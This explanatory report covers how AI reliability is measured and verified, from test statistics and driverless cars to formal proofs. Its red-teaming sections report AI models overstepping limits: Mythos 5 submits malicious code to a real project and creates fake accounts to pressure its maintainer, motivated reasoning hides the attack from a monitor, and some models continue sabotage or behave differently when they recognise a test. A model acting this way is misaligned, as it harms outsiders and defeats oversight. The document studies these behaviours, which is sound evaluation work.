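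If the system failed once, the regulator would insist on a repair and a new test. Littlewood and Wright showed that repeating the original test can be too lenient, even though it gives no credit for the earlier successes, because it also ignores the failure as evidence about the software's quality. By their calculation, a system that fails on the first demand should then have to pass 6,634 in a row. The number falls to 5,635 after a failure on the 1,000th demand, and to 2,033 after a failure at the very end of the test. The calculation leaves out the possibility that the repair introduces a new fault.

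Reliability-growth models use the whole history of repairs to predict the failure rate of a program's latest version. Failures become rarer as testers remove bugs, and the model extends this trend. Butler and Finelli applied one to data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to 0.08% over six bugs. If the trend continued, the program would reach the aviation target after 23 bugs. But the later bugs would appear very rarely. Finding just the last necessary one would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years across the experiment's six programs, and nobody could check in the meantime that the trend still held.

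Voting among several versions of a program doesn't avoid the problem either, because the versions tend to fail together. If two of three versions give the same wrong answer, the vote is wrong, so the system fails at least as often as this happens. To show that the system fails less than once in a billion hours, testers would have to show that such joint failures are at least that rare, which takes just as long.

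Butler and Finelli give an example of how a shorter test can mislead. Suppose each version fails once in 10,000 hours, and joint failures occur once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would most likely show no joint failures. Engineers who concluded that the versions were independent would calculate a system failure rate of about 3 failures per 100 million hours, which is more than 300 times too low.

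### An AI that prescribes acne treatments

Many uses of AI have much less demanding targets. In autumn 2026, the company Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI system issues new prescriptions for acne treatments. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages. For the first 100 patients, a doctor approves each prescription before the patient receives it. For the next 500, the system issues prescriptions by itself and a doctor reviews them daily. After that, doctors review only a weekly sample.

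Doctors will check the prescriptions of at least 500 patients before they start checking only some of them. If they find no errors, they can use the rule of three to conclude with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 3/500, or 0.6%. If the AI system then treated 100,000 similar patients, an error rate within that bound could still mean up to 600 wrong prescriptions.

A record with no errors is unlikely, however. According to the company, clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases. If the true figure is 96% and every disagreement counts as an error, reviewers would expect about 20 errors among 500 patients. The 95% confidence interval for the error rate would then run from about 2.5% to 6%. But two dermatologists can reasonably choose different creams for the same patient, so somebody has to decide which disagreements are errors.

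The reviews are also unlikely to reveal rare harms. If one patient in 10,000 had a dangerous reaction, there would be a 95% chance that none of the 500 did. The pilot also limits such risks by restricting the AI to preapproved treatments applied to the skin and by excluding severe acne. An error rate of 0.6% may well be acceptable for these treatments, but it would be much more worrying for isotretinoin, an oral acne drug that can cause severe birth defects.

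Utah also has an earlier pilot in which an AI renews existing prescriptions. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a law firm's account of the programme, reports that doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug and then a random sample of about 10%. If doctors find no errors in the first 250, the bound for that class is 1.2%. If the system issued another 10,000 renewals and doctors found no errors in the 1,000 they sampled, the bound would fall to 0.3%. Random sampling measures the error rate efficiently, but a 10% sample misses about nine in ten individual errors.

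### Driverless cars

Driverless cars fall between the acne system and the aircraft. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to demonstrate that they are safe. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars had no higher rate, a fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, because an estimate that precise requires data on about 100 deaths.

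Companies have since driven distances of this order with paying passengers. Waymo reported 127 million miles without a human driver up to September 2025, with about 90% fewer serious-injury crashes than it would expect from human drivers over the same distance in the same places. This is substantial evidence, because serious injuries are common enough to detect a large difference over that distance.

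The evidence about deaths was much weaker at that point. At RAND's rate, human drivers would have had about 1.4 deaths in 127 million miles. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had about a 25% chance of no deaths over that distance, so a record of no deaths would not have shown that the fleet was safer. A few hundred million more miles make the comparison much more informative. In the aviation case, by contrast, no realistic fleet could collect enough hours before the system went into use.

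Crash records can also miss dangerous behaviour that doesn't cause a crash. In late 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, reported that Waymo cars had repeatedly driven past stopped school buses, which is illegal because children may be crossing.

### The assumptions behind the numbers

All these calculations assume that the tests resemble future use. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the distribution of inputs must be identical, not just similar. For example, a particular combination of inputs puts some industrial software into a maintenance mode, in which it stops doing its normal job. The supplier's records would normally leave this mode out. If a new customer's equipment occasionally sends that combination, the software will fail, even if all its other inputs match the old ones.

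An operating system shows how hard this condition is to meet. Its behaviour can depend on everything that has happened since it started, including the timing, so the relevant input is the whole sequence from start-up to shutdown, which will almost never occur twice. This is a problem even for a client that Ladkin and Littlewood describe, whose logs of about 100 million failure-free hours seem more than enough for a demanding safety target.

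The relevant conditions may also include something nobody recorded. In another of their examples, a developer assured assessors that its software did not depend on GPS signals. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working properly.

An AI system's test results may not hold when its users change. Results from adults in Utah may not carry over to patients with different skin or to teenagers, and a language model that answers English questions well may do worse in Swahili. Some models can also detect that they are being tested, and may then behave differently. The next section covers inputs chosen deliberately to cause a failure.

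The second assumption is that the tests are independent. A thousand test questions might be 100 questions with ten slightly different wordings each. If the model always gets the ten versions of a question all right or all wrong, the tester has only 100 independent results, and a run with no failures puts the failure rate below 3% instead of below 0.3%. Failures in use can also happen together. When a power cut switched off traffic lights in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars stopped in the streets at the same time, which an average failure rate per mile would not have predicted.

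Testers also have to assume that the system stays the same. Strictly speaking, each new version of a model is a different system with no test record. Most updates change only some of the behaviour, so the old evidence still has some value, but the number of tests does not show how much. Rerunning the old tests helps unless the developers have used them to improve the model. In that case, the new score is weak evidence of how the model handles inputs it has not seen. A company that updates its model every month may never collect enough evidence for a strict reliability target, because each month's tests apply fully only to that month's version.

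### When the test oracle is wrong

Finally, the formula holds only if the test oracle detects every failure. If it misses half of them, 500 tests with no detected failures put the true failure rate below about 1.2%, not 0.6%. A doctor who reviews the AI's acne prescriptions using only the photograph and answers the AI received could miss some of the same problems as the AI. Following up with the patients would be a better check.

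If an oracle wrongly rejects 1% of correct answers, it would report about 100 failures in 10,000 tests of a perfect system. Testers could not show that the real failure rate was below 1% without examining those cases by hand.

This problem now affects how strong AI models are measured. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks from real software projects, and its oracle is a set of tests that the corrected program should pass. According to *SWE-bench Verified* (Epoch AI, 2026), OpenAI said in February that the benchmark had lost its value. One reason was that many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. Another was that models had seen some of the problems in training, so their scores no longer measured performance on new tasks.

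Experts' answers can be wrong too. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, and the model got the right final answer on 49. Several of its answers first looked wrong because they differed from the human solutions, but the errors were in the human solutions, which made the experts' reference answers less reliable than the model on these problems.

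Rechecking disagreements between the model and the reference solution, as in this case, corrects some errors in the reference solution but misses mistakes that both share. Different models' programs often fail on the same inputs, so shared mistakes could become more common if AI models write the reference answers.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from smaller samples

A test that records only "pass" or "fail" doesn't show how close the system came to failing. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a harmless answer 9,999 times and a harmful one the next time. An ordinary test would almost certainly record this prompt as a pass.

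In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Erik Jones and colleagues at Anthropic use the discarded information. They estimate the probability that each prompt in a sample produces a particular kind of harmful output, then look at the riskiest prompts. Larger sets usually contain riskier prompts, and they found that the highest probability rises in a regular way as the set grows. After they transform the probabilities mathematically, the upper end of the distribution is close to a straight line on a suitable graph. Extending the line gives a forecast for a much larger number of prompts. Engineers use similar mathematics, called extreme value theory, to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records.

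The forecasts worked for several kinds of behaviour, including giving instructions for making dangerous chemicals and choosing actions that gain power. They remained useful for up to about 1,000 times as many prompts as the original sample. A company could therefore test thousands of prompts before a release and get some idea of the worst behaviour that millions would produce.

The method needs fewer tests than the rule of three because it also assumes that the trend continues beyond the sample. This assumption is plausible when the dangerous prompts are more extreme versions of those already tested. It fails if some failures have a separate cause that is missing from the sample, such as a secret phrase that makes the model misbehave. The absolute-value function is an extreme case because it has only one failure and no near-failures from which to forecast it.

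Another approach, called importance sampling, is to choose test inputs that are more likely to cause the rare output, then correct for that choice. If a tester draws a certain kind of input 1,000 times as often as it occurs in use, each failure on it counts as one thousandth of a failure. Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested importance sampling on small language models, with outputs as rare as one in a billion. It was more accurate than ordinary sampling and than the methods they tried for extrapolating from the models' internal activity. But the models had at most four layers, and the researchers had specified the distribution of inputs exactly. A company rarely knows the distribution of its users' requests so precisely. Importance sampling can also miss a kind of failure completely if the tester never draws the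 inputs that cause it.

### Where testing is enough

Testing can confirm a modest target if the other assumptions hold. The reactor's shutdown system was a good candidate because the operator had a realistic simulator and could tell whether each shutdown had succeeded. Successive demands were also far apart, so one was unlikely to affect the next. The target was only one failure in 1,000 demands because a simpler backup system without software would shut down the reactor if this one failed. Even demonstrating one failure in 10,000 demands, the best rate that British nuclear guidance accepts for a single computer-based system, with 99% confidence would take 46,000 tests without a failure, or about a month at one test a minute.

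Ashmore argues that even a rough estimate is useful. Engineers often calculate the risk of a whole system by combining the failure rates of its parts. If they assume the software practically never fails, they may spend their effort improving a mechanical part that is already good enough. A tested bound of one failure in 100, even if it is off by a factor of several, could show them that the software needs attention first.

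Testing can demonstrate much more for a fast program that handles each request separately. At a million tests per second, three billion tests take 50 minutes. One failure in a billion *requests* can therefore be a realistic target if another program can check the answers just as quickly, unlike one failure in a billion *hours* of controlling an aircraft. Even the 50-minute test depends on knowing what requests the program will receive.

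When exhaustive testing is feasible, testers don't need to know which inputs are common. A program that takes three 8-bit numbers and three yes-or-no values has about 134 million possible input combinations. The system in Ashmore's tests could cover them all within a day on 32 processor cores, including the time the oracle needed to check each answer.

Testers can sometimes test every input for the most important part of a program, even when the whole program is too large for this. Ashmore gives the example of monitoring software that must put a machine into a safe state under certain conditions. If only a few million inputs meet those conditions, testers can try each one and confirm that the software always acts when it should. They would still need other evidence about how often it stops the machine unnecessarily.

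## What does red-teaming find, and what does it leave unknown?

A red team can find in minutes a fault that random testing would probably miss for years, but it learns very little about how often the system fails.

### How a search beats a random sample

Suppose a program crashes only if its input begins with four particular bytes. Each byte has 256 possible values, so a random input has a 1 in 256^4 (about 4.3 billion) chance of causing the crash. But if the program compares the bytes one at a time and stops at the first mismatch, a fuzzer that tracks which code each input runs can find the bytes one at a time. It tries all 256 values of the first byte, keeps the one that reaches new code, and does the same for the other three, so it finds the crash within 4 × 256 = 1,024 tries.

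The fuzzer is fast because it gets feedback. If the program scrambles the four bytes together and compares only the result, the fuzzer can't tell a near miss from any other miss and has to guess. Someone with the source code could see that a special input exists, with or without the scrambling. So the outcome of a search depends on the searchers' access to the program as well as their skill and budget.

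One crash in 1,024 tries doesn't mean the program fails once in 1,024 uses. Importance sampling can correct for how the searcher chose inputs, but it requires the probability of choosing each one, which nobody knows for a person following a hunch.

### Hunting for bugs with AI

In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected companies access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at finding security flaws, so they could fix their own software. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, the security expert Bruce Schneier mentioned a 27-year-old bug in the operating system OpenBSD and a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg among the model's early finds. He also objected that nobody outside Anthropic knew how often the model raised false alarms.

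By May, Anthropic had run the model on more than 1,000 open-source projects, and it had flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities, rating 6,202 of them high or critical, according to CyberScoop. Reviewers had examined 1,900 of those flagged and confirmed 1,726, or 91%, as reported in Slashdot's *Mythos Detected 23,000 Vulnerabilities Across 1,000 OSS Projects* (2026).

The reviewers picked most of those 1,900 from the 6,202 with high ratings, so the 91% may not hold for the nearly 17,000 others. The model also overrated many bugs, and reviewers agreed that a bug was high or critical in only about 62% of the cases they checked. Commenters on Slashdot argued that many such findings are real mistakes that no attacker can exploit, because another part of the program blocks the dangerous input.

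Even a perfect record on false alarms would not show how many bugs Mythos Preview missed. The 91% would be the same whether the projects contain 30,000 vulnerabilities, in which case the model found most of them, or a million, in which case it found very few.

Finding bugs has also become much faster than fixing them, and discoveries don't help users until someone fixes the bugs. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 findings to the projects' maintainers, who had patched 97, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch*. Several maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, found the low number of patches suspicious and criticised the company for withholding details. Anthropic's explanation was that the usual 90-day period for fixing bugs had only just begun and that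 maintainers were overloaded.

### Bugs that don't cause a crash

Many of the bugs that are easiest to find automatically involve memory, such as reading data the program has already deleted. In an earlier project, Anthropic concentrated on memory bugs because a crash or a standard checking tool can confirm them. A logic bug breaks an invariant, a rule the program should always obey, and is harder to confirm because the program keeps running. For compression software, one invariant is that compressing a file and then decompressing it gives back the original.

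Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compared four ways of using language models to find logic bugs. Pogorelec's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes the experiment. The researchers took 21 known bugs from four programs, including the database SQLite, and gave Claude Mythos 5 the code as it was before each fix. For each bug, the model made three attempts with each method and could submit up to 1,000 inputs per attempt. It got credit if any input made the old and fixed versions behave differently.

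In code review, the model read the code and tested its guesses about what might be wrong. In an informal correctness proof, it tried to argue that the code was right, and any step that failed pointed to a possible bug. The other two methods combined the model with older tools, a fuzzer and a symbolic execution engine. A symbolic execution engine uses mathematics to work out which inputs lead to each part of a program.

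| Method | Bugs found from the code alone | Bugs found when told the invariant |
|---|---|---|
| Code review | 11 of 21 | 20 of 21 |
| Informal correctness proof | 8 of 21 | 21 of 21 |
| Symbolic execution | 0 of 21 | 2 of 21 confirmed (the model had spotted 13 in the code) |
| Fuzzing | 0 of 21 | 1 of 21 |

Much of the difficulty was working out what the program was supposed to do. Once the researchers supplied the rule, the two best methods found almost everything. A precise specification therefore helps bug hunters as well as people writing proofs.

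The experiment had a reliable test oracle only because someone had already fixed each bug. A tester looking for a new logic bug has no corrected version to compare with. In another project, Anthropic had an AI agent infer properties that popular Python libraries should have and then test for them. The agent reported hundreds of potential bugs, and people had to review them before telling the maintainers.

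The logic-bug team also found new bugs. *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude produced dozens of counterexamples when the team asked it to prove that ordinary Rust code cannot misuse memory. One was a five-line program that exposed a fault more than seven years old. The team found over 100 flaws in Linux's eBPF verifier, which is supposed to reject unsafe programs before they run inside the core of the operating system.

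### People and machines against language models

Red-teamers often look for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get around a language model's safety training or filters. In spring 2025, the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a public competition to attack 22 AI agents in 44 simulated workplaces. Participants made 1.8 million attempts to get the agents to break their rules, for example by revealing private data, and more than 60,000 succeeded.

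Only about 3% of attempts succeeded, but an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 3% chance of working, 100 attempts would give about a 95% chance of at least one success. A red-teaming success rate therefore means little without the number of attempts allowed.

Automated red teams can make many more attempts than human testers, and some now do better than humans with fewer. 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes Anvil, an automated red-teaming system that Anthropic built from Claude. In an earlier contest, human testers spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks attacking a filter that blocks dangerous biological information. They found a serious way around it for one of eight test questions and weaker ones for three more.

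Anvil found more serious bypasses than people had in 23 of 24 biology tests and tied in the other. In cybersecurity, it defeated the safeguards in all 24 combinations of task and model, taking between half an hour and three and a half hours each. When trying to extract a model's private reasoning, it found its first substantial leak after 435 requests, compared with about 102,200 for human experts. The testers' skill and time had limited what they found in the human contest, so the filter could have seemed strong on most of the questions.

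### Why safeguards pass old tests and fail new ones

Developers often test a safeguard on a fixed collection of known attacks. If they adjust the safeguard until it blocks every attack in the collection, it may recognise those attacks better without becoming much harder to defeat. An adaptive attacker designs new attacks for that particular safeguard and learns from each response.

In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions tried adaptive attacks on 12 published defences for language models. Most of the defences' developers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated method for producing jailbreaks that worked against the best-defended systems.

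A company can make adaptive attacks harder by giving attackers less feedback, for instance by suspending accounts that repeatedly trigger a filter. This works less well against attackers who need few attempts. Red-teaming has to include such measures, since a safeguard that fails against unlimited attempts may still stop someone whose account is suspended after ten.

### When a search finds nothing

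A clean red-team report is evidence of safety, but how strong it is depends on how likely the team was to find a fault. Let π be the probability, before the search, that a particular kind of fault exists, and d the probability that the search would find it if it did. After a search that finds nothing:

*Probability that the fault exists = π(1 − d) / (1 − πd)*

Suppose a program has a 50% chance of containing a certain logic bug, and we use the results for Mythos 5 as estimates of d. If code review with no hints finds nothing, the probability falls to 32%. If the reviewer is given the invariant and still finds nothing, it falls to about 5%. If a fuzzer without the invariant finds nothing, the probability stays at 50%, because this kind of fuzzing found none of the 21 known bugs. These estimates are probably too optimistic, because people had already found all the bugs in the experiment, and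 undiscovered bugs may be harder to find.

How many bugs red-teaming finds depends heavily on the searcher's ability. Pogorelec reports that, with the same method and no hints, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 bugs, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. A clean report from Sonnet 4.5 would have been almost no evidence that these programs had no logic bugs.

More effort also helps, but with diminishing returns, because searchers tend to find the easy faults first. Two teams working separately can use the overlap in their findings to estimate how many faults remain. Suppose one team finds 20 faults and the other finds 15, including 10 that the first team also found. The second team found half of the first team's faults, so it probably found about half of all the faults, which suggests a total of about 30. Together the teams found 25, so about five remain.

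This calculation assumes that the teams search independently and that all faults are equally easy to find. If both teams use the same AI model, they may find the same 20 faults and miss the same others. The formula would then give a total of 20, which would imply that none remain.

Searchers may also find fewer flaws because they have run out of ideas. Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) describes critical flaws that an unreleased model found in the major browsers and operating systems, which experts had attacked for years. The model combined flaws into longer attacks, including one that could run an attacker's code on a Linux computer without the user clicking on anything.

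Red-teaming results can also depend on where a test scenario starts. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models would sabotage AI safety research and found no confirmed cases. They cautioned that their scenarios covered only some possibilities and that the models might recognise the tests. Later the same month, AISI published results from newer models that it had placed in scenarios where sabotage was already under way. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 4% and Claude Opus 4.6 3%, while Claude Opus 4.7 never did. The two studies used different models, so their results don't contradict each other, but the first could not have shown whether a model would continue sabotage that had already begun.

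A red-teaming report that lists no faults is much more useful if it states who searched, for how long and with what access. It should also give the number of known or planted faults that the same team could find.

### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, AISI was testing how well AI models could hack. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, and the model ran without the cybersecurity safeguards on Anthropic's general-release models. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and acted against real people or organisations. When other models are included, there were 19 such cases in 122 attempts, according to the technical report that Willison (2026) quotes.

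In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attack failed, and AISI knows of no harm. The model's reasoning described the people it was targeting as part of the exercise. *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (Axios, 2026) reports that in August AISI still did not know when the model had understood that its actions were real.

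In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the attack in a simulation with no internet access to find out whether the model had attacked because of a misunderstanding. During long tasks, a model periodically writes a summary of its work and continues from that. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code, added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, and let the model continue. Separately, they asked it whether the attack would cause harm.

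After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and outside the exercise. But when it resumed the task, it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 additions. The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and Mythos 5 still attacked in three of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be between about 3% and 31%.

Järviniemi and colleagues suspect Mythos 5 of motivated reasoning, in which a model reaches whatever conclusion lets it finish the task. When asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence that the maintainer was simulated, although many human programmers keep such files. All the clearly invalid arguments that the researchers identified supported the same conclusion. Such reasoning also makes red-teaming harder, because a monitor that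 reads the model's reasoning may accept the excuse and miss the attack.

The researchers then tested eight models in 100 simulated hacking exercises, running each exercise two to five times per model. Another AI model simulated the surrounding computer systems. They mainly measured how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given in other runs |
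|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
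| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Neither GPT-5.5 nor Opus 5.5 attacked in these tests, but their reasons differed. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because an attack looked impractical, so it might attack if the opportunity were easier. Opus 5.5 usually reasoned that attacking would be wrong or outside its task. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on Opus 5.5's attack rate is 1% if all 300 runs are independent, or 3% if only the 100 scenarios are. Both bounds assume that the model would behave the same way outside a test.

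### Models that recognise a test

A language model can recognise a test without anyone having programmed it to, and may then behave differently than it would in normal use. Other software can do this if someone programs it to, as Volkswagen did when it made its diesel cars detect emissions tests and reduce their pollution during them. Load tests on bridges don't have this problem, because a bridge can't detect that it is being tested.

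Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the situations it classifies as real and never in those it classifies as tests. If it classifies 90% of test runs but only 1% of real uses as tests, testers will measure a misbehavior rate of 1%, while the rate in real use will be 9.9%. Running more tests of the same kind will make the 1% estimate more precise without correcting the error.

Across the 100 exercises, Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of runs that it might be in a test of its alignment, meaning whether it acts as its developers intend. Newer Anthropic models raised this possibility much more often and attacked much less. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement came from better alignment and how much from recognising the test. AISI and Anthropic disagree about this, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code*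 (2026).

Red-teaming can also overstate the risk, because a model that believes nobody can get hurt may attack more often than it otherwise would. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results were fabricated, so its 32% attack rate may overestimate how often it would attack in real use. Even so, the attacks broke the rules of the exercise. And Mythos 5 had treated real people as simulated in July, so a model's belief that it is in a simulation is a poor reason to dismiss its behavior.

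More realistic tests would help, but a test on the live internet can harm people. Testers can instead examine records of ordinary use, which come from real conditions, but they may have to wait a long time for a rare situation to occur.

### Harms that nobody thought to specify

Red-teamers don't need a formal specification. They can start with a vague aim, such as getting a model to do something harmful, and judge whether a result is harmful when they see it. This is a great advantage with language models, because nobody can list in advance everything a model should not do.

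The July test was designed to measure hacking ability, so a score based only on whether the model retrieved the data would have missed the attack on the maintainer. AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute's security team discovered the problem after noticing unusual data transfers. In earlier tests for sabotage, AISI had often found a different problem, which was that models refused to help with safety research.

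Once people have found such a harm, they can write tests for it, as AISI did with its 100 exercises. They can sometimes also write a precise rule against it. "Don't harm outsiders" is hard to express in a formal language, but "no data may leave the test network" is much easier, and a computer can enforce it without judging intent. Such a rule still depends on the software that enforces it. Red teams also attack formally verified systems, including the helicopter described in a later section.

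## How is an AI's output proved correct, and how far has this got?

To prove an AI-written program correct, people first approve a specification of what it must do. An AI model then writes the program and a proof that the program meets the specification. The kernel of a proof assistant checks the proof. If the check fails, the model fixes the proof, or fixes the program if that turns out to be wrong.

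### A small example

In the programming language Python, a range is a series of evenly spaced whole numbers. Starting at 0, going up in steps of 3 and stopping before 10 gives 0, 3, 6 and 9. Suppose a company wants a function that counts the numbers in a range with start a, end b and step s, where a is less than b and s is positive. The specification could be:

*For all such a, b and s, the function returns the number of whole numbers k ≥ 0 for which a + k·s < b.*

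This defines the right answer but not how to compute it. An AI model might propose the formula 1 + (b − a)/s, with the division rounded down. For the range above, the formula correctly gives 1 + 3 = 4.

The model then tries to prove that the formula always works. It can't, because the specification counts only values of k for which k·s is less than b − a, while the formula also counts a k for which k·s equals b − a. With a start of 0, an end of 10 and a step of 5, the formula gives 3, although the range contains only 0 and 5.

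The corrected formula is 1 + (b − a − 1)/s. For whole numbers, "less than b − a" means "at most b − a − 1", so the largest k that counts is (b − a − 1)/s, rounded down. Adding one for k = 0 gives the formula and completes the proof.

CPython, the program that runs almost all Python code, uses this corrected formula. Andrews and Zhang (2026), in *Formalizing CPython*, had Claude Opus 5.5 copy it and thousands of other functions into Lean. The copy's integers wrap around at 2^64, as the original's do, so the proof doesn't wrongly assume unbounded integers. Before proving anything about a copied function, an AI agent compares it with the original on at least 50,000 awkward inputs. A second agent reviews the finished work and tries to break it.

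By November 2026, 4,071 functions had passed this review, and the project had produced 418 bug reports. Most of the bugs are small, but about 55 can crash Python or corrupt its memory when someone runs ordinary Python code.

Attempting a proof can reveal a mistake before anyone has written the program. Category Labs, which works on the Monad blockchain, started with only a written description of how the system would ensure that accounts could pay their transaction fees. Within a few weeks, the company found a bug in the design while trying to prove this in Rocq. It later proved that the actual C++ function for these checks matches its mathematical model.

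Finding bugs this way is easier than showing that none remain. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes how Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's Claude Code, asked Opus 5.5 to formalise one of the company's software kits. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of bug fixes. Tolmach and Klaus consider the bugs real and the method good, but point out that a run like this doesn't establish whether the code is correct. The proofs cover only the model of the code and the properties that the AI chose to write down.

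### Where the specification comes from

The company in the example could write its specification in one line. For larger programs, AI can help write the specification too. In Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Code, described below, one agent drafts the specifications with human guidance, and a separate team of agents writes the proofs. The proving agents can't edit the approved specification. If they could, an agent that got stuck could make the theorem easier.

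Sometimes a program can generate the specification from existing code. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* describes a system that does this for translations from Rocq into Lean. From any piece of Rocq code, the system generates a theorem that every valid translation must satisfy, then uses it to grade the AI's translation. This works because the original code already defines the correct behavior, whereas a program that does something new has no original to define it.

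Microsoft Research's *Formalizing Data Structures and Algorithms with Agents* (2026) found that agents could produce good specifications after several rounds of criticism and revision. But it describes checking that specifications match what people want as perhaps the most important remaining problem.

### Why checking is easier than proving

A checker only has to follow a proof that the prover has already found. If there are ten possible moves at each of 20 steps, the prover may have to choose among 10^20 sequences, but the checker just applies fixed rules of logic to each of the 20 moves the prover submits. It doesn't matter how the prover found them, as with the witness for a common divisor.

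This lets people use proofs that nobody could read. In August 2026, Claude wrote a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, working largely by itself. According to Anthropic, the proof has 13 million lines and uses about 29,500 intermediate theorems. Anthropic reports in a longer account that two independent external checkers also accepted the proof, so readers don't have to rely on a single checking program.

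A model's proof could still assume something it was supposed to prove. To prevent this, Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on. The Fermat proof uses only the three standard ones. Checkers also have bugs, which a later section covers. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes one in Lean.

### From real code to mathematics

A proof assistant works only on a mathematical description of a program. Andrews and Zhang's agents write this description themselves and test it against the original program. If the tests miss a difference, the proof may be about a slightly different program.

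Translation tools can do the job more systematically. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) uses them to translate cryptographic code from the programming language Rust into Lean, where two AI systems write the proofs. Users have to trust the translation tools. They also have to trust the compiler, which turns the Rust code into processor instructions, because a compiler bug could make the running program differ from the verified source.

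Proving a theorem about the machine code itself removes the compiler from the trusted base. Researchers describe mathematically what each processor instruction does to the computer's memory, then reason about the binary, the compiled file that the processor runs. They still have to trust this description, but they can reuse it for other programs. The proofs are far longer because one line of source code can become many instructions. This length was a serious obstacle when people wrote proofs by hand, but it matters much less if an AI writes them. Three large projects from autumn 2026 all used machine code.

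### What proofs used to cost

The standard example of how much work verification took is seL4, a small operating-system kernel. This kind of kernel is the core program that controls the hardware and keeps other programs apart, and is unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant. In 2009, seL4's developers completed a proof that its C code behaved as specified. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), the proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C. That is 23 lines of proof per line of code, and about two lines of C per person per working day. Part of the effort went into tools that later projects could reuse.

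Computer-checked mathematics was similarly slow. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) gives the example of the Feit–Thompson theorem, an important result in algebra. Formalising it took six years and about 150,000 lines of Rocq, and the project finished in 2012.

AI was already useful for this work in 2025, but it needed close supervision. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* found that Claude Code could complete many complex proof steps by itself, with an expert as its "project manager". One proof at Category Labs took four person-weeks that year, and the company now expects AI to do more than 95% of such a proof automatically. ARIA, a British government research agency, also funds work on such tools, and a later section describes its programme.

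### Turning fuzz tests into theorems

In October 2026, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem published proofs about 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs use. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the project. All the libraries were already in OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continually fuzzes open-source software.

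Each fuzz test has an entry point, a short program that takes a string of bytes from the fuzzer and passes it to the library. The researchers automatically converted the tests into theorems, which Claude then proved. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes what the theorems cover, which is roughly this:

*For every input smaller than 64 MB, the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion.*

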